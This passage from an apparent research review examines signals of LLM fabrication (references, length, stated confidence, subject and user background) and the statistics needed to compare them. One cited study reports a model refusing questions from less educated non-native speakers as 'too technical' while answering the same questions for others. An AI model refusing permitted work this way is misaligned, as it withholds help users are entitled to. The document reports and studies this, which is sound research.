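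References provide the best evidence that unreliable text can look different. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, collected 69,557 references from ten models and looked them up in three scholarly databases. Naser then trained a classifier to separate the references that matched a real publication from those that didn't, using only 27 features of the text, such as the number of authors and the length of the journal name. Its AUROC was 0.876. On references from models left out of its training data, the average was 0.834, ranging from 0.672 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini.

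The unmatched references listed slightly fewer authors (1.81 against 2.07 on average), used "et al." less often (5% against 22%) and had slightly more recent dates. These differences are small, and the best single feature, the publication year, had an AUROC of only 0.619. The classifier did well by combining many weak clues, which a person reading a bibliography would find hard to do.

The classifier may have detected badly copied references as well as invented ones. Naser gave each reference a match score out of 100 and counted it as hallucinated if it scored below 80. Agreement on authors and year made up 40% of the score, so a reference that garbled a real paper's author list could fail to match, and it could also look unusual to the classifier. Only 6.0% of the unmatched references had no detectable resemblance to an indexed publication, while 58.3% came close enough that Naser labelled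 them "probable real". But when a model with web search checked a sample of 75 unmatched references, it confirmed only 8 as real. It is unclear, then, how many of the unmatched references were fabricated.

### Length

Longer answers often contain more errors, but the size of the effect depends on the task. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* tested GPT-4o on biographies and on descriptions of things, such as a virus. As the requested length rose from 100 to 500 words, the share of correct claims in the descriptions fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. This drop is even smaller than the four-point drop for biographies, and far too small for a reader to use length to decide which answer to trust.

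The researchers also tested whether early mistakes lead to later ones. They replaced a fact in the first sentence of each biography with a false one and let the model continue. The later sentences were about as accurate as before (91.2% of claims correct, against 90.8% without the change). The researchers attribute the decline mainly to the model running out of facts it has learned well and turning to less certain ones.

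Length is a stronger signal than hedging for short factual answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured how well answer length alone identified hallucinations on three sets of questions. The average AUROC was 0.671 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.693 for Mistral 7B, with longer answers more likely to be wrong. Sadi and colleagues found 0.56 for hedging, although they used different models and questions. The researchers behind *The Illusion of Progress* counted refusals as hallucinations. A refusal is usually longer than a name or a date, so this may have made length look more useful than it is for detecting false answers.

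Models that reason before answering show a similar pattern. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that incorrect responses tended to be longer in nearly every model tested. This held even well below the maximum length, so responses cut off at the limit cannot fully explain it. In *U-Space* (2026), the median length of incorrect reasoning was 1.33 to 4.79 times that of correct reasoning, depending on the benchmark, but the two groups overlapped so much that length could not show whether a particular answer was right. Harder problems probably explain part of the pattern, because they tend to need more reasoning and produce more errors.

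Many models in the Phare benchmark became worse at rejecting false premises when told to be brief, so shorter answers are not always safer. Simple features of an answer's form may add little to other evidence. *HalluCounter* (2025) gave a hallucination classifier each answer's length and punctuation count alongside measures of logical consistency, and the classifier's accuracy improved only modestly.

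### Stated confidence

Users can also ask a model how confident it is, but the usefulness of the reply varies widely. *When Words Fall Short* (2026) tested four smaller commercial models on mathematics problems and measured how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.557 for Gemini 3 Flash, 0.584 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.638 for GPT-5 mini and 0.686 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence was about as weak a signal as hedging was in the study by Sadi and colleagues.

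Sánchez asked six leading models 41 questions about a folder of synthetic financial documents, three times each, and required a confidence score from 0 to 100 with every answer. When the folder also contained irrelevant documents, the models gave 72% of their wrong answers a score of 80 or more. GPT-5.6-sol gave 118 of its 123 answers a score of at least 90, and 81% of those were right, so its scores were little help in finding the wrong answers. Fable 5's scores were more informative. It was right on 89% of the answers it scored at 90 or more, 65% of those it scored from 80 to 89, and one of the six it scored below 60.

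Some of the answers counted as confident errors were correct. The grading software could reject an answer for a difference in format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". Under a provisional rescoring, the share of wrong answers that had a confidence of 80 or more fell from 72% to about 50%. Sánchez, who works for the AI company Toryx, cautions against quoting either figure without saying which scoring produced it.

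ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, got better results from some models. They gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for the probability that each answer was right. They scored the replies with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and someone who guessed among the four options and always stated 25% would score 0.1875 on average.

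Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Gemini answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. If it had stated 82.7% every time, it would have scored about 0.143, so its probabilities helped distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. But five of the 15 models scored worse than the guesser, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367.

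The good scores may overstate how well these models can flag fabrications. A quarter of the questions were designed to be unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. A model can assign a low probability to such a question based on the kind of question it is, which is easier than identifying which of several plausible details in an ordinary answer is false.

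## Do fabrication rates depend on the subject or on who is asking?

Fabrication rates depend strongly on the subject. Language models generally invent more references for little-known topics than for famous ones, and the exact request can matter more than the choice of model. The evidence that fabrication rates depend on who is asking is weaker. Some older models gave less accurate answers to users who seemed less educated, but that research measured wrong answers rather than fabrication.

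### Three mental disorders

Sadi and colleagues found that models got 57.4% of specialist questions wrong and 34.0% of general ones, but many of the specialist questions came from a benchmark designed to mislead. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, Jarman and colleagues, 2025) made a cleaner comparison by changing only the disorder named in the request.

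In June 2025, researchers had GPT-4o write six literature reviews, each with at least 20 references. There were two reviews for each of three disorders. Major depressive disorder has been studied extensively, binge eating disorder less so, and body dysmorphic disorder, a distressing preoccupation with perceived flaws in one's appearance, the least. For each disorder, one review was a general overview and the other covered only digital treatments. The researchers then searched for every reference in Google Scholar, PubMed and other databases.

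GPT-4o supplied 176 references and fabricated 35 of them (19.9%).

| Disorder | General review | Specialised review | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 6% |
| Binge eating | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 28% |
| Body dysmorphic | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | 29% |
| All three | 17 of 102 (16.7%) | 18 of 74 (24%) | 19.9% |

The difference between disorders was statistically significant (*p* = .001). Narrowing the topic had a less consistent effect. The specialised reviews had a higher fabrication rate overall, but the difference could be due to chance (*p* = .21), and for body dysmorphic disorder the specialised review had the lower rate. These tests treat every reference as independent, but all the references came from six responses. One unusually bad response could account for the 46%, so the results are less certain than the *p*-values suggest.

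Most of the fabricated references came with a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give to an article. Of the 33 DOIs, 21 (64%) led to a real article on an unrelated subject, and the rest did not work. A reader who only checked that the link opened would have accepted most of them. GPT-4o also copied real references less accurately for the least-studied disorder. It got every detail right in 64% of the real references on depression but only 29% of those on body dysmorphic disorder. (The paper's abstract gives 59% for the latter, but its table supports 29%.)

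### Well-formed references that don't exist

Rates can also vary widely within one discipline. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for lists of references in 40 fields of computer science and required the lists to be in JSON, a strict machine-readable format. They then used software to look up each title in bibliographic databases and on the web. A reference counted as valid only if the search found a title more than 90% similar, so a real paper with a badly garbled title would also fail. About half of the 332,000 references were invalid. The researchers checked 400 of these by hand and agreed with the software on 392.

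The average rate of invalid references was 28.8% for computation and language, 33.6% for computer vision, 60.3% for databases and 80.2% for digital libraries. Claude Sonnet 4 had a low overall rate of 21.8%, but its rate for digital libraries was 97.2%.

The models themselves ranged from 14.2% to 94.9%, and neat formatting was a poor guide to which ones were reliable:

| Model | Well-formed responses | Invalid references |
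|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100.0% | 21.8% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 99.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5 | 97.9% | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 97.7% | 14.2% |
| Phi-4 | 93.4% | 87.5% |
| Hunyuan A13B | 62.9% | 94.9% |

Across all 13 models, those that followed the format more reliably tended to have fewer invalid references, with a correlation of about −0.55. But much of this correlation comes from two models that often broke the format. Among the other 11, it is about −0.32, which could easily be chance. Correct JSON is also a very basic kind of polish, and these figures don't show whether prose quality would be a better predictor of invalid references.

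Xu and colleagues ran half of the requests with web search and step-by-step reasoning turned on, which made no consistent difference. But they reached the models through an intermediary service and could not use each company's full search tools.

Naser found differences between more distant disciplines. Across ten mostly smaller models, the share of references without a match was 26.6% for language processing and AI, 39.4% for biomedical research, 41.8% for climate and environmental science, and 50.1% for structural engineering. Many of the unmatched references closely resembled real papers, and when Naser accepted looser matches, the highest rate for any model fell from 56.8% to 23.8%. Some of the difference between fields may therefore come from garbled details or missing database entries rather than invented references.

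Naser also compared the influence of the model, the field and the prompt's wording, which asked for either recent or foundational papers. The measure was Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (a perfect one). It was 0.236 for the model, 0.193 for the field and 0.115 for the wording. All ten models did worse on recent papers, with 74.1% of references unmatched, against 55.0% for foundational ones. Both figures are higher than the audit's overall rate of 41.7%, probably because the overall rate includes prompts that gave the models a list of real papers to choose from.

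Fabrication rates from different audits are hard to compare because the audits used different prompts and matching rules. GPT-5 had a rate of 50.9% in the audit by Xu and colleagues, while the smaller GPT-5-mini had only 11.4% in Naser's. Xu and colleagues required a fixed number of references, whereas Naser told models to cite only papers they were confident existed.

Naser concludes that models fabricate references only when someone asks for them, because 3,030 responses to prompts that did not request references contained none. But those prompts told the models not to cite anything, so the result mostly shows that the models followed the instruction.

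### Requests that cannot be met

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, compared how much the request and the model each mattered in programming. They wrote 270 requests that no program could satisfy. Some broke a mathematical limit, such as counting the distinct items in an endless stream with a fixed amount of memory. Others named a software package that did not exist. The right response was usually to point out the problem. They gave 17 open-weight models these requests and 91 similar requests that had a solution.

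The models wrote code with no real basis for 54% of the impossible requests, and about two-thirds of those responses carried no warning. They refused another 31%, and in most of the remaining cases they found a legitimate way to help, such as correcting a misspelled name. They wrongly refused only one of 1,547 solvable requests.

One request was for help with *dotenv-vault-lite*, a made-up JavaScript package. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave an installation command, sample code, a set of options and a security tip, and 16 of the 17 models failed on the same request. This is dangerous in practice because an attacker can publish malicious software under a name that models tend to invent.

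Failure rates varied greatly with the type of request. They were 94% for nonexistent JavaScript packages, 63% for Python ones and 33% for nonexistent features of Java, but only 14% for misspelled names of real packages. Differences between requests explained 34% of the variance in outcomes, and differences between models explained 15%.

Some of this gap arises because 270 requests can fit more random variation than 17 models can. By a rough calculation, correcting for this would lower the request's share from 34% to about 31%, which is still twice the model's share. The choice of requests matters more. Dasu and colleagues included both obvious misspellings and convincing fakes, and a more uniform set would have lowered the request's share. The study does not contradict Naser, who found a slightly larger effect for the model than for the field, because four broad fields capture far less detail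 than 270 individual requests.

Larger models were much better at recognising mathematical impossibilities. Models with at least 80 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) failed 32% of the time, compared with 84% for those with 7 billion or fewer. For nonexistent packages and features, the improvement was smaller, from 88% for the smaller models to 61% for the larger ones. This may be because a famous theorem can appear many times in training data, while most nonexistent packages are never mentioned.

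### Recalled or rebuilt

The usual explanation for differences between subjects is how often they appear in the text used to train a model. It works as follows:

1. Training adjusts the model to make each next word in its training text more probable. Every time the same title and authors appear together, that combination becomes more probable.
2. When a user asks for a reference, the model produces it piece by piece. For a famous paper, one continuation is far more probable than the others at each step, so the model reproduces the real record.
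3. For a rarely mentioned paper, many continuations are about equally probable. The model has still learned the general pattern of references in the field, so it produces typical surnames, a typical title and a typical journal.
4. The result looks like a reference either way. Nothing in the process requires the combination to exist.

*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2026) describes a marketing paper that GPT-4.1 invented, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making". Two of the listed authors have the surnames of researchers who wrote a real marketing paper together. The title begins like that of a different real paper, and the journal is real.

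To test the explanation, Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 topics in computer science and checked all 100 references by hand. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 described real papers but contained errors, and 17 matched no known paper. For the real papers, Niimi scored how closely GPT-4.1's version resembled the true record. The correlation between this score and the logarithm of the paper's citation count was 0.75.

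Niimi estimates that accurate recall starts to replace fabrication when a paper has around 90 citations and becomes nearly perfect at around 1,250. GPT-4.1 began to get titles and first authors right at fairly low citation counts, but usually got the co-authors and journal right only at about 1,000 citations. The accuracy of the year was unrelated to the citation count.

Other audits fit this account. When Xu and colleagues repeated their requests, models tended to name the same real papers again, especially famous ones, but invented different papers each time. The share of invalid references rose from 27.6% for those dated 2000 to 98.75% for those dated 2025, a year that the models' training text barely covered. In Naser's audit, the typical verified reference had been cited several hundred to about 1,100 times, depending on the model, while the typical paper in those fields had been cited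 50 to 100 times.

In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) collected 108,000 references from nine open-weight models. The first two references in a response were the most accurate, possibly because models began with the papers they had learned best. This may help explain why the specialised review of body dysmorphic disorder had a fairly low fabrication rate, since GPT-4o gave only 17 of the 20 references requested for it. Models also got author lists wrong much more often than titles, which suggests they often remembered part of a reference and filled in the rest.

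Chen and colleagues also asked for the references in eight citation styles, such as APA and IEEE. The error rate for each part of a reference differed by less than four percentage points between styles, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

None of this proves that frequency in training text determines whether a model fabricates. A paper that doesn't exist has no citation count, so Niimi's correlation of 0.75 excludes outright fabrications and measures only how accurately GPT-4.1 reproduced real papers. Citation counts are also only a stand-in for how often a paper appeared in the training text, which Niimi could not see. Niimi cites more direct evidence from earlier researchers, who counted the relevant documents in training text and found that models answered questions more accurately when there were more of them.

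The threshold of 1,250 citations is particularly uncertain. Niimi chose it by looking at where near-perfect references began to cluster in a sample of 100 from one model. GPT-4.1 still made mistakes with some papers cited far more often. It gave the wrong journal and year for one with 12,218 citations, and it added "A Review and New Perspectives" to the title of another with 19,612. Niimi suggests that the model blended several similar papers in the second case, so being well known may not help if a paper is easy to confuse with others.

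Frequency doesn't easily explain every difference between fields either. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, 57.3% of references in artificial intelligence were invalid, although models were presumably trained on a great deal of text about AI. Grok raised the average because all of its references in this field were invalid, mostly combinations of example papers from the prompt. Without Grok, the average would still be about 54%. Busy fields might also have lower rates because they contain more real papers, so a title that a model pieces together is more likely to match one.

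### What users reveal about themselves

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested whether a model's accuracy changes with the person asking. They put a short biography of an imaginary user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions, some about common misconceptions and others from science exams. The imaginary users differed in education, fluency in English and country of origin. They tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B, which are all now old models.

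On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than with no biography. The effect was less consistent on the science questions, where GPT-4's small drop for less educated users was not statistically significant. Accuracy fell most for less educated non-native speakers.

Some of Claude's drop came from refusals, which counted against accuracy. Claude declined almost 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. In some refusals it said the subject seemed too technical for the user, even though it answered the same question correctly for others. Neither the refusals nor the wrong answers were fabrications, because a refusal only withholds information and the models chose their answers from fixed options.

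The biographies may also have exaggerated the effect. Language models wrote many of them, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies relied on stereotypes. Few people introduce themselves this way before asking a question, although chatbots that remember past conversations may collect similar information.

For *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions*, Ni, Qadir and colleagues (2026) created 2,075 mental health questions by combining a user's background, a topic, a situation and an emotional tone. Three people checked each of Llama 3.3's free-form answers for false clinical statements or made-up resources, and found them in 6.5%. The rate ranged from 0% for administrative and legal questions to 10.9% for questions about medication.

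To test the effect of users' backgrounds, the researchers then paired questions that had led to hallucinations with questions that had not, matching them on topic, situation and tone. The users' backgrounds did not differ significantly between the two sets of questions.

This is weak evidence that background makes no difference, because each trait was rare. Only 1.9% of the questions identified the user as a woman, for example, and 2.7% as a caregiver. The test uses only pairs in which one question mentions the trait and the other doesn't. At these rates, there would be only about five to seven such pairs among the study's total of at most 134, one for each answer with a hallucination. The exact version of the test needs at least six, all pointing the same way, to reach significance at the 5% level. The same method found no significant effect of topic or tone either, despite the large differences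 in the raw rates for topics. It did find that questions that led to hallucinations described situations in more words (21.9 against 17.1) and in a way that was harder to read, across 76 pairs matched on background, topic and tone.

Claiming to be an expert can change an answer without necessarily making it more accurate. Sadi and colleagues asked five models 50 medical questions. Answers averaged 188 words for an anonymous user, 259 for a user who claimed to be a patient and 268 for one who claimed to be a physician. The difference between patients and physicians was not significant, so the models seemed to respond to any stated identity rather than to expertise specifically. The researchers did not check whether the longer answers were more accurate.

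In the programming study, models did not fabricate more when users said they were beginners. They failed on 43% of the impossible requests that began by saying the user was learning the language, 44% of those phrased as casual questions with no mention of learning, and 64% of those that asked for an example for internal documentation. Dasu and colleagues think models are more likely to go along with a request that sounds like routine, approved work. However, they worded each request in only one way, so differences between the requests may account for some of the gap.

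Users can also tell the model itself to act as an expert. Linardon and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to write as an academic researcher, and it still fabricated a fifth of its references. They did not repeat the reviews without this instruction, so its effect on the fabrication rate is unknown. Sadi and colleagues cite research showing that assigned roles can change a model's accuracy, but they tested only what users said about themselves.

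## How can the effects of polish, subject and model be separated?

Researchers can separate the effects of polish, subject and model by comparing answers that differ in polish but are otherwise alike, or by running an experiment that changes only the polish. Comparisons can account only for influences that researchers have measured, and a careless adjustment can remove part of the real effect along with the bias. Experiments avoid most of these problems, but it is hard to change an answer's style without changing its content.

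### Confounding

Suppose researchers check 200 answers, half of them polished, and count how many contain a fabrication. The numbers here are invented:

| Subject | Polished answers | Plain answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 of 80 (10%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Specialist | 8 of 20 (40%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| Both | 16 of 100 (16%) | 34 of 100 (34%) |

Polish makes no difference to the fabrication rate within either subject group. Polished answers contain far fewer fabrications overall because 80 of the 100 are about easy subjects, compared with 20 of the 100 plain answers, which makes subject a confounder.

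The simplest remedy is to give both styles the same mix of subjects. If half the questions were easy and half specialist, the fabrication rate would be (10% + 40%)/2 = 25% for both. Researchers can also match each answer with a similar one and compare only within pairs, as Ni and colleagues did with mental health questions. Both methods need more data as the number of confounders grows. Five factors with three levels each would split the answers into 243 groups, many of them empty. Regression needs less data because it usually assumes that each factor has the same effect regardless of the others.

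### The mixed-effects model

Regressions for yes-or-no outcomes usually use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 10% fabrication rate means odds of 1/9 and log-odds of −2.20, and a 40% rate means odds of 2/3 and log-odds of −0.41. Log-odds can take any value, so adding effects never produces a probability below 0% or above 100%.

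A suitable regression for fabrication is:

log-odds of fabrication = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × polish + *b*₂ × specialisation + *b*₃ × length + *u* + *v*

Here *u* is a term for the question and *v* is a term for the language model that answered it. The parts work as follows:

- The intercept, *b*₀, is the log-odds for a plain answer of average length to an easy question. In the invented table it would be −2.20.
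- The polish coefficient, *b*₁, is the change in log-odds when an answer is polished and everything else stays the same. In the table it would be 0. Raising *e* to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio, which here is 1.
- The specialisation coefficient, *b*₂, would be −0.41 − (−2.20) = 1.79, an odds ratio of 6.
- The length coefficient, *b*₃, is the change for each additional 100 words, say. This assumes that going from 100 words to 200 matters as much as going from 900 to 1,000.
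- The question term, *u*, allows some questions to attract more fabrications than others of the same kind. The regression assumes that these terms follow a bell curve centred on zero, and it estimates how wide the curve is. If a question has only a few answers, the regression pulls its estimate towards zero.
- The language-model term, *v*, does the same for each system's general tendency to fabricate.

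Statisticians call this a mixed-effects model because it mixes coefficients that are the same for every answer with terms that vary by question and system.

The regression has three weaknesses. Five language models give a poor estimate of how much language models vary, and the four search engines in the 2023 audit would give a worse one. The regression also assumes that the question terms are unrelated to polish. If polished answers are more common on questions that are easy for some unmeasured reason, the polish coefficient will include part of that difference. Adding each question's average polish as another term can avoid this, because *b*₁ then reflects only differences between answers to the same question. Finally, a single coefficient for polish hides any variation between subjects. If polish is harmless on easy questions but misleading on specialist ones, the regression needs a term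 for the combination of polish and subject.

### Why repeated questions break ordinary tests

Standard tests such as the chi-squared test treat every answer as independent. But if one language model gets a very hard question wrong, others probably will too. Sadi and colleagues, who asked five models 142 questions with and without a key detail, published both ordinary tests and mixed-effects results for the same answers:

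| Comparison of error rates | Ordinary test | Mixed-effects model |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist against general questions | odds ratio 2.61, *p* = 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | odds ratio 7.42, *p* = 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Key detail missing against present | odds ratio 1.69, *p* = 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | odds ratio 4.12, *p* = 4.0 × 10⁻¹² |

For specialist questions, the ordinary test greatly overstated the evidence. The study had 64 specialist questions and 78 general ones, and got ten answers to each by putting two versions of it to five models. Some of the specialist questions might have been unusually hard, and getting more answers to the same questions can't rule that out.

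Every question appeared in both versions, so its difficulty affected both sides of the comparison. The ordinary test did not account for this pairing and treated differences in difficulty between questions as noise, so it understated the evidence that the missing detail had an effect.

A simpler paired test supports the second result. In 469 cases, a model answered both the complete version of a question and a version with a detail missing. It was right only on the complete version in 97 cases and only on the incomplete version in 20. If the missing detail made no difference, these 117 cases should have split about evenly.

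### Why one study reports odds ratios of 1.69 and 4.12

The odds ratio of 1.69 comes from pooling all the answers. Models got 52.0% of their answers wrong when the detail was missing and 39.1% when it was present, and (0.520/0.480)/(0.391/0.609) = 1.69. The figure of 4.12 estimates how much the odds change for a particular question. The two can differ greatly even without confounding.

Suppose there are only two questions, one easy and one hard, and removing a detail multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by exactly 4 for each:

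| Question | Wrong when complete | Wrong when incomplete | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10.0% | 30.8% | 4 |
| Hard | 90.0% | 97.3% | 4 |
| Average | 50.0% | 64.0% | 1.78 |

The pooled odds ratio is only 1.78, although both questions have an odds ratio of 4 and appear equally often in each version. Multiplying the odds by 4 has little effect on a probability near 100%, so the average moves less than it would for a question of medium difficulty. Statisticians call this property of odds ratios non-collapsibility.

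The more the questions vary in difficulty, the larger the gap. Sadi and colleagues estimated a standard deviation of 2.8 on the log-odds scale, which is very wide. If models got a typical question wrong half the time, they would get a question one standard deviation harder wrong 94% of the time and one that much easier wrong 6% of the time. A standard approximation converts a within-question odds ratio to a pooled one by dividing its logarithm by √(1 + 0.346 × *s*²), where *s* is this standard deviation:

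1. The divisor is √(1 + 0.346 × 2.8²), or about 1.93.
2. The logarithm of 4.12 is 1.416, and 1.416/1.93 is about 0.73.
3. Raising *e* to the power of 0.73 gives about 2.1.

Differences in question difficulty therefore explain most of the gap between 4.12 and 1.69. For the specialist questions, the same calculation reduces 7.42 to about 2.8, close to the pooled 2.61.

Both figures are legitimate. The within-question ratio describes what happens to a given question, while the pooled ratio describes the overall mix. Neither means that errors became four times as common, and a reader would probably learn more from the percentages, which show a rise of about 13 points. It would also be wrong to conclude that one study found a larger effect than another because its within-question ratio is larger than the other's pooled ratio.

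### How declined questions change the answer

The same study shows how the treatment of declined questions can reverse a result.

| Measure | Detail present | Detail missing |
|---|---|---|
| Right, out of all questions | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Declined or asked for clarification | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| Wrong, out of attempted answers | 39.1% | 52.0% |

Wrong answers became slightly less common as a share of all questions but much more common as a share of attempted ones. A company needs the share of all questions to estimate how many false answers its users will receive, but a reader deciding whether to trust an answer needs the share of attempted questions.

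Comparing attempted answers also means comparing different sets of questions. The published counts imply that models got the complete version wrong about 46% of the time when they answered only that version, and about 36% of the time when they answered both. Models therefore tended to decline the incomplete versions of harder questions, which made their remaining answers to incomplete questions look better. Counting only the cases in which a model answered both versions raises the pooled odds ratio from 1.69 to about 1.96, close to the 2.1 predicted above.

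Nobody can know what the models would have written if they had answered every incomplete question, but their error rate would have been between 34.5% (if they had got every declined question right) and about 68% (if they had got every one wrong).

In a study of polish, an instruction to sound confident might lead a model to answer questions that it would otherwise decline. The confident answers would then cover more hard questions, so comparing only attempted answers would mix the instruction's effect on what the model writes with its effect on which questions the model attempts.

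### Separating polish from preference

Researchers who study perceived quality have a similar problem, because people may prefer a model for its content, its style or both. Rankings built from pairwise votes usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a strength and assumes that:

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B

In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added terms for the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold passages. They divided each difference by the two answers' total, so answers of 20 and 40 tokens have a difference of 0.33, while answers of 500 and 520 tokens have a difference of 0.02. The remaining strengths are estimates of how often each model would win if both answers had the same style.

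Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the adjusted ranking has been the default view since May 2025. Arena also publishes unadjusted versions of its text, vision, search and document rankings.

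Huang and colleagues used the same method in a study where AI agents trained chatbots from a common starting model and people voted on the results. In the first round, NVIDIA's own version of the chatbot scored 1,182 points and the best agent-trained one scored 1,161. By the usual formula for such ratings, this gap means NVIDIA's version would win about 53% of the time. With style controlled, the two were almost level, at 1,095 and 1,094.

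Similar features are hard to tell apart, however. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website similar to Arena. This table shows how much the odds of winning rose for each standard deviation of difference in a feature, depending on what else the regression included:

| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
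|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |

The last column uses about 10,000 fewer votes because some language measurements were missing. Long answers tend to have more headers, lists and bold text, so the estimated effect of a feature tested alone includes effects of the others. Estimates can be very unstable with fewer votes. In the study by Huang and colleagues, the coefficient for bold text fell from 0.223 in one round, with about 800 usable votes, to −0.007 in the next, with about 1,100.

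Adjusting for all the style features moved 36 of the 116 models on Compar:IA at least ten places in the ranking, and gpt-oss-120b fell 48. But Zilinskas and colleagues compared both rankings with outside benchmarks and found no evidence that the adjusted ranking measured capability better. They recommend publishing both. Removing the measured style differences still leaves a preference, which can reflect tone or flattery as well as accuracy.

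Automated judges need similar corrections. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) shows how easily length can change the score. The baseline model's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible.

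Their correction predicts the judge's preference from the model's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then recalculates the win rate with the difference in length set to zero. The range of win rates narrowed to 41.9–51.6%, and the rank correlation with Arena's human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.07).

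Setting the length difference to zero can mean guessing about answers that a model rarely or never wrote. To test this weakness, Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about the same length. The uncorrected win rate was 3.7%, but the basic correction raised it to 25.9% because it treated the answers' poor quality as an effect of their length. Penalising large length coefficients reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected figure.

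### When adjusting for length is a mistake

Whether to adjust for length depends on why the lengths differ. If complicated questions lead to answers that are longer, better organised and more often wrong, comparing answers of similar length removes some of the confounding. But if polishing an answer makes it longer, some of the effect of polish comes through the added length, and adjusting for length hides that part of the effect.

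Suppose each claim has a 2% chance of being fabricated, plain answers make 10 claims and polished ones make 20. The chance of at least one fabrication is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%, for a plain answer and 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%, for a polished one. Plain and polished answers with the same number of claims would have the same risk. Polish would therefore raise the risk of receiving a fabrication, but only by adding claims. A researcher who reported only the result adjusted for number of claims would miss this increase, which matters more to a reader.

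Adjusting for length can even create a false link between polish and fewer fabrications. Answers might be longer for two unrelated reasons, either because they include headings and examples or because the model doesn't know the answer and rambles. Among long answers, the plain ones would more often be long because the model rambled, so polished answers would contain fewer fabrications than plain ones of the same length, even if polish had no effect. Statisticians call this collider bias, and it is a real risk here because several studies have found that wrong answers tend to be longer.

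In preference data, too, length may be partly a sign of quality. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that an answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other answer, and only 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Adjusting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth. But an extra 2,000 tokens can contain useful information as well as padding, and we can't tell from the votes which of the two people liked.

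In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effect of length from that of information. When they repeated the text of GPT-4's answers three times, which added length but no information, a GPT-4 judge preferred the answers less often than the originals. When they asked for more detailed answers, the judge preferred them more often. They concluded that length raises win rates mainly by adding information. However, they based their measure of information on how unpredictable the text was, and an invented detail can be as unpredictable as a real one, so their result doesn't show that the judge was rewarding true information.

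Hu and colleagues propose comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length. This avoids the need for a formula to predict what would happen at equal lengths, but it addresses the same question as the regression. Neither method can show whether a longer answer's extra length justified its win.

The adjustment for loading time in Scale AI's report may also be excessive. People tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, and adjusting for this moved the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before answering from second place to seventh. Scale AI suggests that people may associate a longer wait with a more thorough answer. But if the extra reasoning produced better answers, the adjustment would also have removed some of the model's real advantage.

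### Rewriting the style while keeping the facts

An experiment can avoid many of these problems. A researcher rewrites an answer in a different style without changing its facts, then randomly assigns readers to rate one version or the other. Since both versions have the same subject, claims and source model, any systematic difference in the ratings must come from the rewriting.

A rewrite usually changes more than the researcher intends. Language models make rewriting easy, but they also correct spelling and alter the tone and length. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *RATE* using reward models, which score answers as a stand-in for human preferences. In one test, they took film reviews that began with a vowel, added spelling errors, and asked GPT-4o to rewrite each review to begin with a consonant. A reward model gave one misspelt review −7.6 and its rewrite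 −5.6, but GPT-4o had also corrected the spelling without being asked, so the 2-point difference can't be attributed to the first letter alone.

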